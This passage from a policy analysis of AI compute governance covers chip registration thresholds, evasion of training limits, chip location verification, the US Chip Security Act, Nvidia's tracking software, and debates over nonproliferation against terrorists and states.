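Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how many sites would have to register. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. Five American companies own 71% of them and keep most of those in very large data centres, which leaves about 4.6 million with other owners. If the average remaining site has 1,000 H100-equivalents, about 4,600 sites would have to register. If it has 100, the number is 46,000. The average is a guess, and the total has grown since, so the estimate is good only to within a factor of ten. Some small owners might also move their chips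 into a shared monitored facility, which would lower the number.

The limit covers more sites as chips get faster. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips is equivalent to about 18 H100s, so any university laboratory that bought one would exceed the limit. The AMD server that ran Kimi K3, at about 20 H100-equivalents, would also exceed it. No current training-compute law would make a group register such a server, so the limit would close a gap. But Puri estimates that ten old V100 chips could run a large disinformation or fraud campaign, and those chips would be far below the limit.

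Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would have serious drawbacks. Countries would forgo useful AI, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. However, they think the current course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. They also say that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

### Rahman's remedies

Rahman, who works at the same institute, thinks the 16-chip limit is too easy to get around because developers can now train one model across many sites. In his simulation, two separate clusters of 16 H100s each could exceed 10^24 FLOP within two years by using lower-precision calculations that double the chips' speed. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million.

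A strict agreement could also make slow, secret training more worthwhile. Rahman estimates that in today's market, a run longer than about four and a half months is a waste of money, because a rival can start later with better chips and methods and still finish ahead. If an agreement slowed progress, a run could last two years before reaching that point, but informants and inspectors would also have more time to discover it.

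Rahman rates six possible remedies. The first four columns of the table summarise his ratings, and the last gives a weakness he concedes. He recommends the first four remedies.

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Many existing chips lack the necessary features |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | One country's scheme has little reach abroad |
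| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Raises costs without preventing evasion |
| Surprise inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | A run may survive the loss of a site |
| Slower internet connections | High | Low | Extreme | Far too many customers to police |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | The traffic is encrypted and modest in volume |

Rahman rates none of these measures as less effective against private groups than against states, which is the opposite of the usual claim about compute governance. The ratings are his untested judgement, but the pattern makes sense because a government can hide an operation on its own territory, protect it from inspectors and punish informants, whereas a private group has to operate somewhere that a government could search.

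The 16-chip rule counts only a cluster's speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them can hold a much larger model without being registered. Rahman would therefore also require registration for any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. He estimates that this would reduce the largest model an unregistered cluster could hold from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion, and raise the cost of a secret 10^25 FLOP run by about half, from $31 million to about $46 million. The increase would deter a start-up more than a group with the billion dollars Aum Shinrikyo reportedly had.

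He expects the memory limit to affect few lawful users, since an eight-chip H100 server has only half that much memory. That comparison is out of date for the newest hardware. The single AMD server that ran Kimi K3 must have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, because the model's 1.56 terabytes of weights filled two-thirds of it.

Rahman argues that whistleblowing is especially useful against training across many sites, because each site needs people to install and maintain the machines, and any of those people might talk. This is convincing for his largest example, a 10^26 FLOP run with thousands of clusters, but much weaker for a 10^24 FLOP run, which needs only two. Aum also shows that information alone may not be enough, because making poison gas was not a crime in Japan at the time. Under an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, an unapproved training run would at least be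 illegal.

The United States is closest to adopting rewards for whistleblowers, though only for reports of illegal chip exports. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give informants between 10% and 30% of the fines collected. Officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Rahman wants a similar scheme for unauthorised training runs, because a sect that bought its chips lawfully would not have broken any export rule.

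He also thinks that investigators could easily detect private purchases on the scale that secret training requires, much as banks detect customers who split their deposits. This seems too optimistic, since Alan Hao Hsu spent seven months buying chips for smuggling before agents emptied the warehouse. A $1.6 million order would attract much less attention.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check relies on the time a message takes to travel. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply with cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

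maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip smuggled to Shenzhen would take at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. Researchers have demonstrated this way of checking a chip's location on H100s.

A check like this could have exposed the alleged deception in the Supermicro case, because a dummy server could not have proved that it contained a particular chip.

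Location checks would be much less useful for finding a private group. Hendrycks and colleagues say that timing can locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is enough to identify the country but not the building or the owner. If a Japanese sect had 3,250 chips in Osaka, the checks would correctly show that they were all in Japan. To find the sect, officials would also need a register of owners, and someone would have to notice that one of the owners was the sect's front company.

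### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States may soon require some form of tracking. The Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location checks on every advanced chip for export within 180 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

A later version is more flexible. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which was offered in the House, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips. The mechanism could be a location check, regular audits of the customer's premises, or statements from a trusted American company that it still controlled the chips. The amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches or geofencing (which disables a chip outside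 a permitted area), both of which Hendrycks and colleagues want to make possible.

By November 2026 the Senate had included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval the Act needed agreed to put it in the final bill with few changes. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

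Under the June text, the mechanism has to show whether someone has illegally moved a chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that the Commerce Department adds. Chips in the United States are exempt. The mechanism would therefore not flag a private group that lawfully bought chips in Japan, or check a group that keeps its chips in the United States.

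One provision in Huizenga's text could matter more for private groups. It allows but does not require the department to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip the text covers. The record would be close to the registry that Hendrycks and colleagues want. It would not expose a front company by itself, but police who already suspected a sect could use it to find out whether the sect or its companies had bought chips.

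*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia acted before Congress, announcing on 30 November that newer cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips, known as neoclouds, must run its free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. Eastland notes that an industry group including Nvidia had earlier described chip tracking as untested and possibly infeasible. That objection is harder to maintain now that Nvidia requires some customers to use tracking software.

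Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if each had the computing power of three H100s, together they would make up less than 2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia also plans to inspect some sites after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate. The requirement does not apply to a group that owns its chips. If a group rents chips, the requirement reveals where the provider's machines are, but not what the group is doing with them.

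More ambitious controls are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that reliably counts the operations a chip performs, and another four years to get it into enough machines. Toner's figure for how long a capability takes to spread from a world-class cluster to a laptop is a "couple of years", which is shorter than those two stages combined.

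### Do controls on chips get stronger or weaker over time?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect controls to strengthen as owners replace old chips with new ones that have better security features. Toner, responding to their paper, argues that efforts to keep a fixed capability from terrorists would become "more and more invasive—and less and less effective", because each year they would have to cover smaller amounts of compute.

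If every chip made from now on were tracked, and the world's stock kept doubling about every nine months, today's untracked chips would make up only about 6% of the stock in three years. But even if half of them had broken down by then, millions would remain, and a small cluster needs only 16 chips.

Meanwhile, the compute needed for a given level of ability would have kept falling. On the trend Kembery cites, matching GPT-4 takes about 5 × 10^23 FLOP today and would take about 2.5 × 10^22 in three years. Sixteen H100s could perform the smaller amount in under seven weeks. The trend may not last, and a private group would probably be less efficient than the developers who set it. The calculation still supports Toner's position, because tracking 94% of chips does little to stop a group that needs so few of the untracked ones.

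Scher and colleagues try to deal with this by restricting algorithm research as well as chips. If that worked, the compute needed for a given ability would fall more slowly, and the 16-chip limit would stay useful longer. But governments would have to control ideas, which are much harder to inspect than hardware. Barnett's finding that about half of 36 important innovations needed no more than eight H100s suggests that limiting researchers' chips would not be enough.

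Toner accepts some controls, including short delays to the release of dangerous capabilities, and thinks built-in chip controls might help verify an agreement between the United States and China. She also acknowledges that if AI advances very quickly, adapting to it may not prevent a catastrophe. She suspects that some people who argue for nonproliferation on the grounds of terrorism are at least as worried about AI escaping human control. Scher and colleagues say openly that loss of control is their priority, and Toner's argument about fixed capabilities does not apply to their main aim of stopping progress at the frontier.

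### Do states share an interest in denying terrorists?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even hostile governments can cooperate against terrorists. The United States worked with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure uranium and chemical weapons in Russia because neither country wanted them to reach anyone else. They say the United States might similarly persuade China to keep track of its own chips.

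The smuggling cases suggest that China wants more chips than American law allows, which is compatible with wanting to keep them from terrorists. China would also find it easier to accept a system in which each country kept its own register than one that showed Washington where every Chinese cluster was. But not every government has an interest in keeping chips from terrorists. Some use armed groups or criminal hackers as proxies, and Hendrycks and colleagues count small pariah states among the "rogue actors" they want to stop.

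Cooperation on chips would not be enough if one country allowed its companies to publish dangerous models. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. They also want AI companies to protect their weights against well-resourced terrorist organisations, but think that stopping the best state hackers is unrealistic, partly because trying to would drive away foreign researchers.

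### Is there a physical bottleneck?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because its main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. To make nonproliferation work, they say, governments would eventually have to restrict open-weight models and even access to hosted ones. They compare this with the US government's abandoned attempts to control encryption software.

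Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws. They describe nonproliferation as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. That criticism is fair when applied to chip controls alone, but Hendrycks and colleagues combine them with protection for model weights and safeguards on the models. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience needs many parts of government to work together, which they say the United States does badly.

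AI does have a physical bottleneck in advanced chips. They are at least as hard to manufacture as enriched uranium, since nearly all of them depend on one Taiwanese company and one Dutch supplier. A shortage of chips has held back even large Chinese developers with government support. Catching up also takes some time, as the months without an open equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview show.

For a private group, however, the comparison with uranium fails in two ways. The compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year, whereas physics sets the amount of uranium a bomb needs. Anyone can also copy a trained model for free, while each new bomb needs its own uranium.

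Chips also have far more lawful owners than weapons-grade uranium does. Tens of thousands of companies, universities and hospitals may have a reason to own an eight-chip server. A 16-chip limit could require officials to track thousands of sites, most of them harmless. The nuclear arms treaty that Rahman cites as a precedent for surprise inspections allowed the United States and Russia to carry out up to 18 each per year.

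In other respects, chips are easier to control than uranium. A chip's identity can be verified, and chips may one day be able to stop working in unauthorized locations. They also become obsolete within years, so a security feature added to new chips can gradually reach most of the world's computing power.

The last difference is that nobody can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, but people can carry out a chemical, biological or computer attack without AI. Aum made sarin decades before language models existed. For a biological attack, the closest equivalents to uranium are the pathogen and the specialised supplies needed to produce it. Aum apparently lacked a dangerous strain, which suggests that controls on those materials might stop a group even if it had all the chips it wanted. A cyberattack needs no such material, and the main protection is for defenders to fix security flaws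 before an attacker finds them.
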